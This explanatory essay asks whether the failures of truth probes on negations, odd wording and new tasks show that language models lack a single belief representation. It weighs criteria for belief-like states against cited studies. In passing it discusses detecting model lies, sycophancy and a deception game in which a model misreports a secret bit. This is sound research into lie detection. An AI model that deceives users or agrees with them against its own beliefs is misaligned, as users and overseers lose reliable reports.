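# Do the generalization failures of truth probes show that language models have no single belief representation?

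## What is a truth probe, and what would a single belief representation be?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses numbers from inside a language model to estimate whether the statement the model is processing is true. A language model predicts text piece by piece, which doesn't require a record of which statements are true, but such a record would often improve its predictions. Since about 2022, researchers have trained probes to look for one, partly to detect lies. If a model internally marks a statement as false but outputs it anyway, someone with a working probe could notice.

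Researchers dispute whether the probes find what their makers hope for. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argued that two leading methods failed to generalize in very basic ways, and that such methods would probably miss a model's beliefs even if it had some. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that a probe can fail on new material even when the model has the right internal feature, because the probe's makers did not find it. The disagreement is partly about data, but a good part of it comes from different ideas of what a "representation of truth" or a "belief" inside a model would be.

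### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A language model given the sentence "The city of Paris is in France" splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network reworks the vector at each position separately (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

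An activation, usually written h, is the model's vector at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. If each word and the full stop count as one token, the Paris sentence has eight tokens and produces 256 activations, of which a typical truth probe uses one.

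Researchers usually pick the last token, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation over "Paris" cannot reflect whether the sentence is true, because "France" comes later. Attention can draw on the whole sentence only at the end. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prefer the full stop to the last word, because the activation over "France" can carry a good deal of information about France itself. However, the last position is also where the model prepares whatever comes next, so when the prompt ends in a question, the activation there may mix an assessment of the text so far with the upcoming answer. Researchers agree less on how to choose the layer.

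Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which are not. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional. In a neural network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights, the parameters set by training. A truth probe reads only activations, so it can detect, at most, the judgement a model makes while processing a sentence.

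### How a probe works

The most common kind of probe is linear. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation h by the matching number in w and adds the results, which measures how far h lies along the direction of w. The constant b shifts that score, and the sigmoid maps it into the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as an estimated probability that the statement is true. The vector w is the truth direction. Researchers find it by running statements with known truth values through the model, saving the activations, and fitting w and b by logistic regression, which pushes p up for the true statements and down for the false ones. Fitting the probe does not change the model, and the probe's input is only the activations, not the text.

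There is a simpler recipe. Average the activations of the true statements to get μ₊, average those of the false statements to get μ₋, and take the difference:

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

The truth direction depends somewhat on how one fits it. Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions, even when the two probes are equally accurate on their training statements. If the model also represents an unrelated feature along a line that is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference. That improves the classification, but w no longer points along the truth feature. Marks and Tegmark therefore treat the difference of means as the better candidate for the feature, and add a correction only when the test statements come from the same distribution as the training statements. The corrected vector is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance matrix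 of the activations around their class means.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. If three true statements score 5, 4 and 2, and three false ones score 3, 1 and 0, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones, which is still informative. Flipping the sign of a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 gives one with 0.9, though one has to know that the flip is needed. AUROC also ignores the cut-off between "true" and "false". Adding 100 to all six scores leaves the AUROC at 8/9, but a classifier with its cut-off at zero would then label every statement true.

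Transfer is a probe's performance on a domain or context it was not trained on. A domain is a class of statements defined by subject, task or kind of truth. For example, a researcher might fit w on statements about cities, freeze it, and compute the AUROC on statements about arithmetic. The result describes only that vector, not the others that could have been fitted.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

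When a probe does well, people tend to conclude that the model "represents truth". That phrase can mean any of the following.

1. In each domain, some probe can decode truth from the activations.
2. One direction decodes truth in all domains.
3. One decoding scheme, possibly more complex than a single direction, decodes truth in all domains. A decoding scheme is the rule that turns an activation into a reading of true or false, including where to look and which sign means true.
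4. The decoded state functions as the model's belief.

The second claim entails the first. It also entails the third, since a single direction is the simplest decoding scheme. Neither the first nor the third entails the second, and an invented model with only two numbers in each activation is enough to show this. The first number, f, is +1 if the statement sounds familiar and −1 otherwise. The second, m, is −1 if the topic attracts popular myths and +1 otherwise.

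| Statement | f | m | Truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | true |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | false |
| Bats can see. | −1 | −1 | true |
| Bats are blind. | +1 | −1 | false |

In the geography domain, a probe with w = (1, 0) separates true from false perfectly, and in the myth domain one with w = (−1, 0) does, so the first claim holds. The second claim is false because no single direction works for both domains. With weights w₁ and w₂, the true geography statement outscores the false one by 2w₁, while the true statement about bats outscores the false one by −2w₁, and these differences cannot both be positive. A probe with an AUROC of 1 in one domain therefore has an AUROC of 0 in the other. Marks and Tegmark describe a more realistic case with the same structure, in which a feature such as "close association" correlates positively with truth in plain sentences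 about cities and negatively when the sentences contain "not".

In this model, the product f × m is +1 for both true statements and −1 for both false ones, so there is a rule that decodes truth everywhere. It is less clear whether that rule should count as one scheme, and so whether the third claim holds. If any rule were allowed, the third claim would follow from the first, because one could always combine the separate probes with a list of when to use each. Herrmann and Levinstein count it as a different decoding scheme if the direction of truth flips with the subject matter. They are more lenient about location. If complex sentences have to be read at later layers than simple ones, the method can still count as uniform, provided a theory predicts which layer to use for a new sentence. The important requirement seems to be that the rule extends to sentences nobody has labelled yet.

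Using several directions does not by itself go beyond the second claim, either. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for a probe designed by Bürger and colleagues. The probe measures an activation along a truth direction and a polarity direction (polarity is whether the sentence is affirmative or negated), then passes a weighted sum of the two measurements through a sigmoid. A weighted sum of two projections is a projection onto a single combined vector, so the readout still uses one direction. In contrast, no single vector can reproduce the product f × m.

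Suppose the invented model also has a third number, t, which is +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, in every domain. The direction (0, 0, 1) then decodes truth perfectly, so the second claim is true. But if the later layers compute the next word from f and m alone, changing t has no effect on the output. It would then be odd to call t the model's belief, and the fourth claim fails.

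Chalmers distinguishes two principles behind many theories of mental content: information (what a state correlates with) and use (what the state brings about). Probe accuracy is evidence only about information, and Chalmers reports the standing objection that correlations are easy to find. Herrmann and Levinstein require both information and use. On their account, an internal representation of truth is a mechanism by which a model tags sentences as true or false and uses the tags to work out what to output. They develop this idea into formal criteria for belief.

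Even a number that the model uses may represent something other than truth. Researchers can label only settled, uncontroversial statements, and for those, "true" coincides with "accepted by most educated people" and with many other properties. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists as a limitation that even truth probes that transfer well to other datasets may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

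The fourth claim does not depend on the second. If the later layers of the two-number model computed f × m and relied on the result whenever a user asked whether something was true, the model would have something like a belief without having a single truth direction at the layer the probe reads. A single belief representation therefore requires the third and fourth claims together. One scheme must work across domains, and the state it decodes must function as a belief. A universal truth direction would be the simplest such scheme, but others are possible.

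### Truth, belief, assertion and correct answers

Studies differ in what they attach the labels "true" and "false" to. For example, a model might wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Asked to play a character who gets capitals wrong, it might write "Canberra is the capital of Australia." The statement is true, but the model believes it is false and asserts it anyway. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs match the facts, from honesty, which is whether its statements match its beliefs. In this example, the model is neither accurate nor honest, even though its statement is true.

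Marks and Tegmark probe the truth of factual statements in the input. They explicitly set aside correct question answering, dishonest expressions of opinion, and compliance with an instruction to answer wrongly. There is no answer key for what a model believes, so researchers need a stand-in. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as whatever its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. Ying and colleagues use a similar method to study sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users. They ask a question plainly, treat the answer as what the model believes, and ask again after a self-described expert has stated a different view. Both procedures are sensible, but they use what a model asserts in a neutral setting as the measure of what it believes in every other setting. Anyone who thinks a change of context can change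 the belief itself will not accept that measure.

Other studies probe whether the model's own answer is correct. A model usually endorses its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones, so a probe trained to detect correctness may well be detecting the model's judgement of its answer instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, gives an example where the two differ, in which a model gives 14 × 14 as 197 and then, when asked whether this is correct, puts a probability of 0.86 on "Yes". *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) similarly suggests that probes trained on true and false statements may capture the model's own judgement about the world and not truth as such. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fits a probe to the correctness of a model's first answers and declines to call the resulting vector a truth direction.

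The design of a training set can also make labels coincide. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, describes a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. In ally conversations, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes always match, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. In rival conversations the two are always opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the other. An AUROC near zero for truth in rival conversations is therefore what we would expect if the probe had been tracking the prescribed answer. Jayabahu adds that "truth" here means the bit in the prompt, and that recovering it from the activations would not establish that the model believes it or uses it.

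The question is whether the failures of truth probes on new sentence forms, tasks and contexts show that no single decoding scheme works across domains to identify a state that functions as a language model's belief.

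## What must an internal representation satisfy to count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to different degrees, and the better it meets them, the more sense it makes to treat it as a belief. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) scored models on these criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*.

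The usual ways of finding out what someone believes work badly on a language model. An economist can let a person choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and infer which one the person thinks is more likely, but a model cannot collect the dollar. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the model. They want a candidate state to play the role of belief in the model's processing and to be useful to the people studying the model. Their use requirement comes from the idea that beliefs guide action, and their accuracy and coherence requirements come from the idea that beliefs help explain why the model performs well. Their uniformity requirement comes largely from the needs of the people interpreting the model, which affects what a failed probe can show.

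### Accuracy

A probe's readings should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. We attribute beliefs to a model to help explain its success, so there is little point in doing so if that success doesn't depend on the model getting things right.

The criterion resembles the principle of charity in the philosophy of radical interpretation, which studies how one could work out a stranger's beliefs from scratch. Lewis (1974) asked how to work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson had posed a harder version in which, as Chalmers explains, the interpreter has only behaviour to go on. Both thought the interpreter must start from a charitable assumption. Davidson assumed that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true, while Lewis assumed that Karl believes what we would have believed with his evidence and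 training, mistakes included.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered a standard closer to Lewis's, on which the model's beliefs need only be reasonable, but rejected it for practical reasons. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet, and easier to check whether its beliefs are true. They concede that reasonableness may be the better standard for a model trained on specially made data, which could reasonably lead it to false beliefs. A low score therefore counts against a candidate representation only if we have independent reason to think the model knows the answers.

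The choice of questions matters for the same reason. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language starts with simple matters like whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. Researchers testing a model likewise have to start with settled facts and leave out contested claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". But truth coincides with many other properties on settled facts, so a probe's accuracy on them is not enough to identify a belief.

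### Coherence

If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. Its reading of "the cup is to the right of the dog" should match its reading of "the dog is to the left of the cup". If it works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author", it should also work on the two joined by "and". Herrmann and Levinstein count all of these as requirements of coherence. Theories of rational belief generally assume something similar. More basically, if the readings for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" are far apart, it is unclear what the model is supposed to believe.

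One advantage of coherence is that researchers can test it without knowing the correct answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should add up to 1.

However, many things other than belief are coherent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this for contrast-consistent search, a method that trains a probe without labels. The method turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If p₊ and p₋ are the probe's outputs for the two, training minimises the sum over all questions of

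[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities do not add up to 1, and the second penalises one that puts both near 0.5. But a probe could track any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, by outputting p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the feature is present and the reverse when it is absent. Both terms would then be zero for every question, so this probe would score as well as a perfect probe for truth.

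The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they appended either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews, then trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of them instead identified the random word perfectly.

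A stricter test than this method could also require consistency across conjunctions and longer logical combinations. That would rule out some properties other than truth, but not all of them. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "true at world w", where w is some possible world other than ours, also satisfies coherence. If Paris is in Japan in w and everything else there fits with that, the statements true at w are as consistent with one another as the statements true in our world.

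These requirements all concern beliefs at one moment. The standard Bayesian view adds a rule for changing beliefs: someone who learns E should set the new probability of A, P₁(A), to P₀(A | E), the old probability of A given E. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time in this or any other way. Philosophers agree much less about such requirements than about consistency at one moment, and the techniques for comparing a model's beliefs at different times are immature. It is also unclear over what period the beliefs would have to be stable, since the weights change during training and a standard model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to expect certain beliefs to withstand new information within a single conversation.

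*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) raises an objection that this omission leaves open: a state of acceptance could meet all four criteria. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose at hand. A defence lawyer may accept during a trial that the client is innocent, and reason from this consistently, without believing it. The paper argues that telling the two apart would require varying the evidence and the practical stakes to see which of them changes the state. That seems right, and the four criteria do not include such a test.

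### Use

Tree rings, for example, carry information about a tree's age without representing it, according to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026). The use criterion requires that the model tend to use the candidate state as one would use a belief when computing its output.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief by altering the state and observing how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If a researcher pushed the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that the model was relying on the state as a belief about umbrellas.

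Herrmann and Levinstein describe simpler experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who asked a model whether a statement was true, altered its activations along the truth direction, and measured the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False". A change in these probabilities shows that the direction affects the output, but it is weaker evidence of belief than the umbrella case would be. The altered state might be a plan to answer "True" that has no bearing on anything else the model does. Such a plan would not explain a change in practical advice as easily.

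Use is also difficult to test in general, because researchers do not know what a model is trying to do. If they change its representation of "people" from plural to singular, it should predict "is" next instead of "are". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict, because a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both do better with true beliefs but would write different things. A state can also influence the output without tracking truth, so use alone cannot identify a belief either.

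### Harding's conditions

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions for a model's activations to represent a property of its input, such as whether a noun is singular. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

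Harding also proposes a test for each condition. For information, a probe has to predict the property on inputs it was not trained on. For use, the researcher removes information about the property, leaves information about other properties roughly intact, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the model used the information that "man" is singular, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" would not count as evidence of this use, because both verbs are singular.

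A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting the suspected error and checking whether the model's output improves. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the suspicion is right, the model should now give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

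Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information condition to their accuracy condition, and Harding's use condition to their own. They consider the misrepresentation condition redundant, because anything that represents truth could assign a statement the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops this condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. The condition may well be redundant in a theory, but testing for misrepresentation is valuable for truth probes. When a probe labels a true statement false, either the probe has misclassified the model's internal state or the model itself is mistaken. If correcting that state improves the model's own answers, that is evidence that the model was mistaken.

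Harding's conditions are relative to a task, which *Representation in large language models* criticises in a general account of representation. This relativity matters a great deal for a single belief representation, because a model could satisfy all three conditions for truth with one state when it answers questions about cities and with an unrelated state when it does arithmetic. None of Harding's conditions connects the two states, and neither does accuracy or use, so uniformity is needed to connect them.

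### Uniformity

Uniformity requires the same representation, read by the same decoding scheme, in every domain, whether the statements are about the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers or the qualities of a job applicant. At one extreme, a single direction at a single layer would represent truth for every sentence. At the other, no direction would be consistent even within a narrow domain. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to lie in between.

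Their main reason is practical. Researchers can train and check a probe only where they already know the answers, but they want to use it where they don't. If the representation is uniform, a probe that works on cities and numbers can also detect what a model represents as true about a job applicant. A probe can meet the accuracy and coherence criteria on the available statements while tracking something other than truth, and uniformity would help with this problem.

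Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model failing the uniformity criterion might still track truth in a more elaborate and piecemeal way. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They also acknowledge that requiring uniformity goes against the spirit of accounts of belief that do without internal representations.

Herrmann and Levinstein also call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and say that what satisfies it depends on the available methods. For example, they are lenient about which layer a probe reads. Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers as sentences become logically more complex, so a theory of which layer to read could turn an apparent failure of uniformity into a success. Herrmann and Levinstein deny that this weakens the requirement, because one method must always work across domains and only the range of possible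 methods changes.

One objection to this criterion is that a model could fail it this year and satisfy it next year, without any change to its weights, because someone had invented a better probe. Uniformity would then seem to be a fact about the interpreters rather than the model.

The objection is only partly right, and it helps to write the condition out. Let V be a class of decoders, for instance all linear probes. A model is uniform relative to V if

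there is a decoder d in V such that, for every domain D, the AUROC of d on D is at least τ,

where τ is whatever level of performance one requires. The interpreters choose V and τ. Once they have chosen, the model's activations settle whether the condition holds. The two-number model with the statements about cities and bats is not uniform relative to linear probes, and it is uniform relative to decoders that may multiply two numbers. Both are facts about the model.

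*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) treats information similarly. The amount of usable information is objective, but it depends on the decoder. For example, an encrypted message carries a lot of information about the sender's plans in the classical sense, but someone without the computing power to decrypt it can use none of it.

Refuting uniformity is a bigger problem. When a probe d trained on cities fails on arithmetic, that rules out only d. Even if every linear probe fails somewhere, a defender of uniformity can enlarge V, the class of allowed probes, which may add a probe that works everywhere and can't remove one that already does.

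With no limit on V, the condition becomes trivial. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make the mild assumption that a model never gives two different sentences exactly the same activations. The activations then contain as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence itself. A powerful enough decoder could therefore reconstruct the sentence and check it against an encyclopedia. It would correctly label sentences as true or false in every domain the encyclopedia covers, even if the model had no beliefs about those domains.

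Tests of the use criterion don't reliably exclude such decoders either. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a common test of whether a network runs a particular algorithm. The researcher fits a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, copies the value of one variable from one input into the processing of another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions and with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task passes this test on any network that solves the task. In their experiments, the maps even scored 100% on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

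Something has to restrict V, and Sutter and colleagues suggest looking at generalization. Their task was to predict which of two named people receives an object, and the fitted map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise require a scheme to work in new domains. This requirement excludes a list of separate probes, which has no probe for a new domain, but it doesn't exclude the encyclopedia, which would generalize very well.

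Harding's account contains a better restriction, which is to limit V to rules that the model's later layers could plausibly be applying. For Harding, a message carries information only relative to a way of decoding it, and the decoding that matters is the one those layers perform. A probe is a proxy for them. This restriction excludes the encyclopedia. The two-number model passes if its later layers multiply the numbers and rely on the product, and fails otherwise.

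On this reading, uniformity is a fact about the model, and experiments could provide strong evidence against it. Researchers might find that altering one state changes a model's answers about geography but not arithmetic, while altering another does the opposite. If they also found that the two states do not feed into a common one at a later layer, the model would have two representations. This is difficult to test in practice because nobody has a full account of which decoders are plausible proxies. Harding suggests that decoders should be linear and no larger than necessary, but treats both constraints as provisional and the general question as open.

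The restriction also has a drawback for Herrmann and Levinstein, who want a representation that people can measure. A state that the model reads in the same way everywhere, but that no human can decode, would satisfy the restricted version but not theirs. Their version is the relevant one for building a lie detector, but whether a model has a single belief representation depends on how the model itself reads the state.

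Another difficulty is that Herrmann and Levinstein allow a change of layer within one scheme but not a flip of sign. A theory that predicts the layer could just as well predict the sign. Researchers could then read the model's beliefs in new domains, which is the main reason for wanting uniformity. Ruling out sign flips makes sense for simple linear probes, which Herrmann and Levinstein mostly discuss, but it is hard to defend as a general rule.

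A scheme for reading a model's beliefs should be complete before it is tested. Anyone who proposes a richer scheme after a probe fails should say in advance which layer to read in the next domain and which sign means true, so that another failure counts against the scheme. If they choose the layer or the sign after seeing the labels, they have not proposed a single scheme.

The table gives the four criteria with uniformity in this stricter form.

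| Criterion | What would satisfy it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly correct readings on settled questions that the model should be able to answer | Readings near chance on those questions |
| Coherence | Matching readings for sentences with the same meaning, and consistent ones for negations and conjunctions | Very different readings for two wordings of one claim |
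| Uniformity | One scheme, complete in advance and plausibly similar to what the later layers do, that works in new domains | Separate states for separate domains, with no common state at any layer |
| Use | Altering the state changes answers and advice as a change of belief would | No effect on the output, or an effect unrelated to the content of the belief |

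## Where do truth probes fail to generalize?

One of the earliest truth probes seemed to transfer well to new subjects. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell collected about 6,000 true and false statements on six subjects, including cities, companies and scientific facts. They trained small neural networks on a language model's activations for statements on five subjects and tested them on the sixth. The networks' good results on the sixth suggested that they detected something general.

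Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b and added a large set of statements about capitals. They probed three late layers of the 60-layer model for the truth of the input. Accuracy on the left-out subject ranged from 0.69 for chemical elements to 0.97 for capitals, although the statements about capitals overlapped with those about cities. Accuracy on scientific facts was 0.81 to 0.83.

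### Negated sentences

The probes' accuracy was only 0.37 to 0.41 on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and 0.43 to 0.56 on negated statements about companies.

Across the two sets and three layers, five of the six scores are worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would read each negated statement the same way as its affirmative version, so it would be wrong about the negated statement whenever it was right about the affirmative one. Its accuracy on the negated facts would have been about 0.17 to 0.19. The actual scores are higher, so the negation must have changed many of the readings, but it did not make them reliable.

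The original training data contained almost no negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the affirmative statements plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 0.53 and 0.60. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere.

The second test is weaker evidence than it looks. The 550 negations made up only about 3% of the training statements, so a probe could still fit the other 97% using a feature that works only on affirmative sentences. The training set also contained the affirmative version of every test statement, with the opposite label, so a probe that had partly memorised the facts would have got their negations wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann accepted that more negations would probably produce better probes, though they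 had conceptual doubts about the whole approach.

They did not train a probe on the negated facts themselves, so the failure has two possible explanations. The activations for negated sentences might contain truth in a form that the old probes could not read, or they might not contain it in any form that such probes can read. Training a new probe on some of the negated facts and testing it on the rest would distinguish the two. If the new probe succeeds, the information was there and the old probes failed to transfer. If it also fails, the old probes had nothing they could read, and their failure is no evidence that the model represents truth in two different ways.

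Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, negated Azaria and Mitchell's statements, then trained and tested a non-linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B on the negated versions. They found no loss of AUROC and attribute the generalization failure to the trained probe rather than the model's representation. Llama 3.1 8B is newer than LLaMA 30b, so the result doesn't settle what the older model represented, but it makes missing information a less likely explanation for the failure.

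A probe can also score below chance by picking up on wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures this by training a classifier on the words of the statements, without any activations, and transferring it the same way as a probe. When trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y", this classifier has an accuracy of 0.00, because any two different numbers that make one sentence true make the other false, so every cue it has learned predicts the wrong answer. Marks and Tegmark's truth probe scored 0.07 on the same test with Llama-2-13B, about what we would expect if it had learned which numbers tend to come first. The same method and statements produced a different kind of failure in the larger Llama-2-70B, where the probe scored 0.55, close to chance.

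The wording classifier scored 0.35 when trained on statements about cities and tested on their negations. But wording cannot explain the probes' successes. With training on both kinds of number comparison and testing on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier scored 0.49 and the probes scored 0.97 on both models.

### A probe trained without labels

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, pairing each sentence with its negation. The method's loss has two terms. The consistency term is zero when the probe's outputs for the pair add up to 1, and the confidence term is the square of the smaller output.

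Suppose the outputs are 0.6 and 0.4. They add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero, and the confidence term is 0.4² = 0.16. Moving the outputs to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces the confidence term to 0.0001, and so does moving them to 0.01 and 0.99, because the loss doesn't depend on which sentence is true.

A probe can therefore achieve a very low training loss by outputting 0.99 for every affirmative sentence and 0.01 for every negated one. About half of the affirmative sentences are true, so its accuracy would be about 0.5. Burns and colleagues, who devised the method, tried to prevent this by normalising the activations of affirmative and negated sentences separately, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The two groups then have the same average, which should hide the difference between them.

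It did not hide it from Levinstein and Herrmann's probes. The table gives their results, counting layers from the end of the model.

| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

At two of the layers, the probe had learned to detect negation. At the third, it reached a low loss in some other way, but its accuracy was no better. The lowest possible accuracy here is 0.50, because the method doesn't determine which sign means true, and researchers use whichever sign gives the higher accuracy.

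These probes had a hidden layer of 100 units, which made them nonlinear and able to pick up differences that normalisation leaves in place, such as how the numbers in an activation vary together. Levinstein and Herrmann thought a more sophisticated normalisation would probably work better.

The probes never found truth in the first place, so this was not a failure of transfer like the negation result. At least some of the information was present, since probes trained with labels had read the truth of affirmative scientific facts from the same three layers with an accuracy above 0.8. The most likely cause is the loss, which Farquhar and colleagues proved does not single out truth. Burns and colleagues had often reported accuracies above 80% on other models and datasets, but only 62% on average for GPT-J, the one model in their study with the same type of architecture as LLaMA.

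### Unusual wording

Haller and colleagues also studied changes that, unlike negation, should preserve a sentence's meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. They probed ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters for the truth of the input.

To measure how unusual a sentence is for a model, they used perplexity, which is

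exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens and uᵢ is the i-th token. If a model gave every token in a sentence a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. For one family of models with public training data, they checked that sentences with high perplexity do tend to contain phrases that are rare in that data.

For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, and AUROC fell as perplexity rose. Translation lowered AUROC more than the other changes did, although it did not measurably raise perplexity. The standardised slope of AUROC against perplexity varied greatly between models. It was −0.07, almost flat, for Gemma-3 4B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study.

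Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the statements, so their results show a loss of decodable information but don't test whether a probe transfers. They conclude that the models' knowledge is brittle. That may be right, but a model could also know a fact well and fail to recognise it in a sentence full of typos. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B directly whether the altered statements were true, its answers also got worse, with a steeper slope (−0.64) than the probes (−0.43 and −0.46). We would expect this if the model could no longer tell what the sentence claimed.

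They tried to rule out the model's ignorance as the cause by repeating the analysis on exam questions it had answered correctly, and the decline was about as steep. But the model had answered those questions in their original wording, which doesn't show that it understood the altered versions. Either way, the model seems to represent the truth of oddly worded sentences less clearly, and the experiment gives no reason to think that it represents their truth in a different place.

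### From one task to another

Most of the evidence about different tasks comes from studies of another kind of probe, which predicts whether the model's own answer is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked four models questions from ten datasets, let them answer freely, and compared the answers with the known solutions. The models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without training to follow instructions. The datasets included trivia, film roles, mathematics, common sense and the sentiment of film reviews. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether its answer was correct.

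The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer. If a model writes a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, the activation over "Hartford" is more useful than the one at the end of the sentence. In the instruction-trained Mistral model, probes on the last answer token reached an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.97 on all ten datasets when trained and tested on the same dataset. Correctness was therefore decodable in every domain, so when probes failed on other datasets, the cause was poor transfer rather than a missing signal.

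Orgad and colleagues measured transfer by the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a reversed ranking also counted as a success. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the measure cannot fall below 0.5. They then compared the transferred probes with a baseline that uses only the lowest output score the model gave to any token of its answer. The probes rarely beat this baseline, and when they did, it was mostly between datasets that require similar skills, such as trivia and film roles. They concluded that models have several skill-specific mechanisms for encoding truthfulness and no universal one.

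The comparison shows that a transferred probe is of little practical use to someone who can already see the model's output scores. The probe may still have used different information, since two detectors can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. Even if the transferred probes were detecting the model's confidence in its answer, that would be a weak reason to deny that they had found a belief, because confidence in an answer is closer to belief than correctness is.

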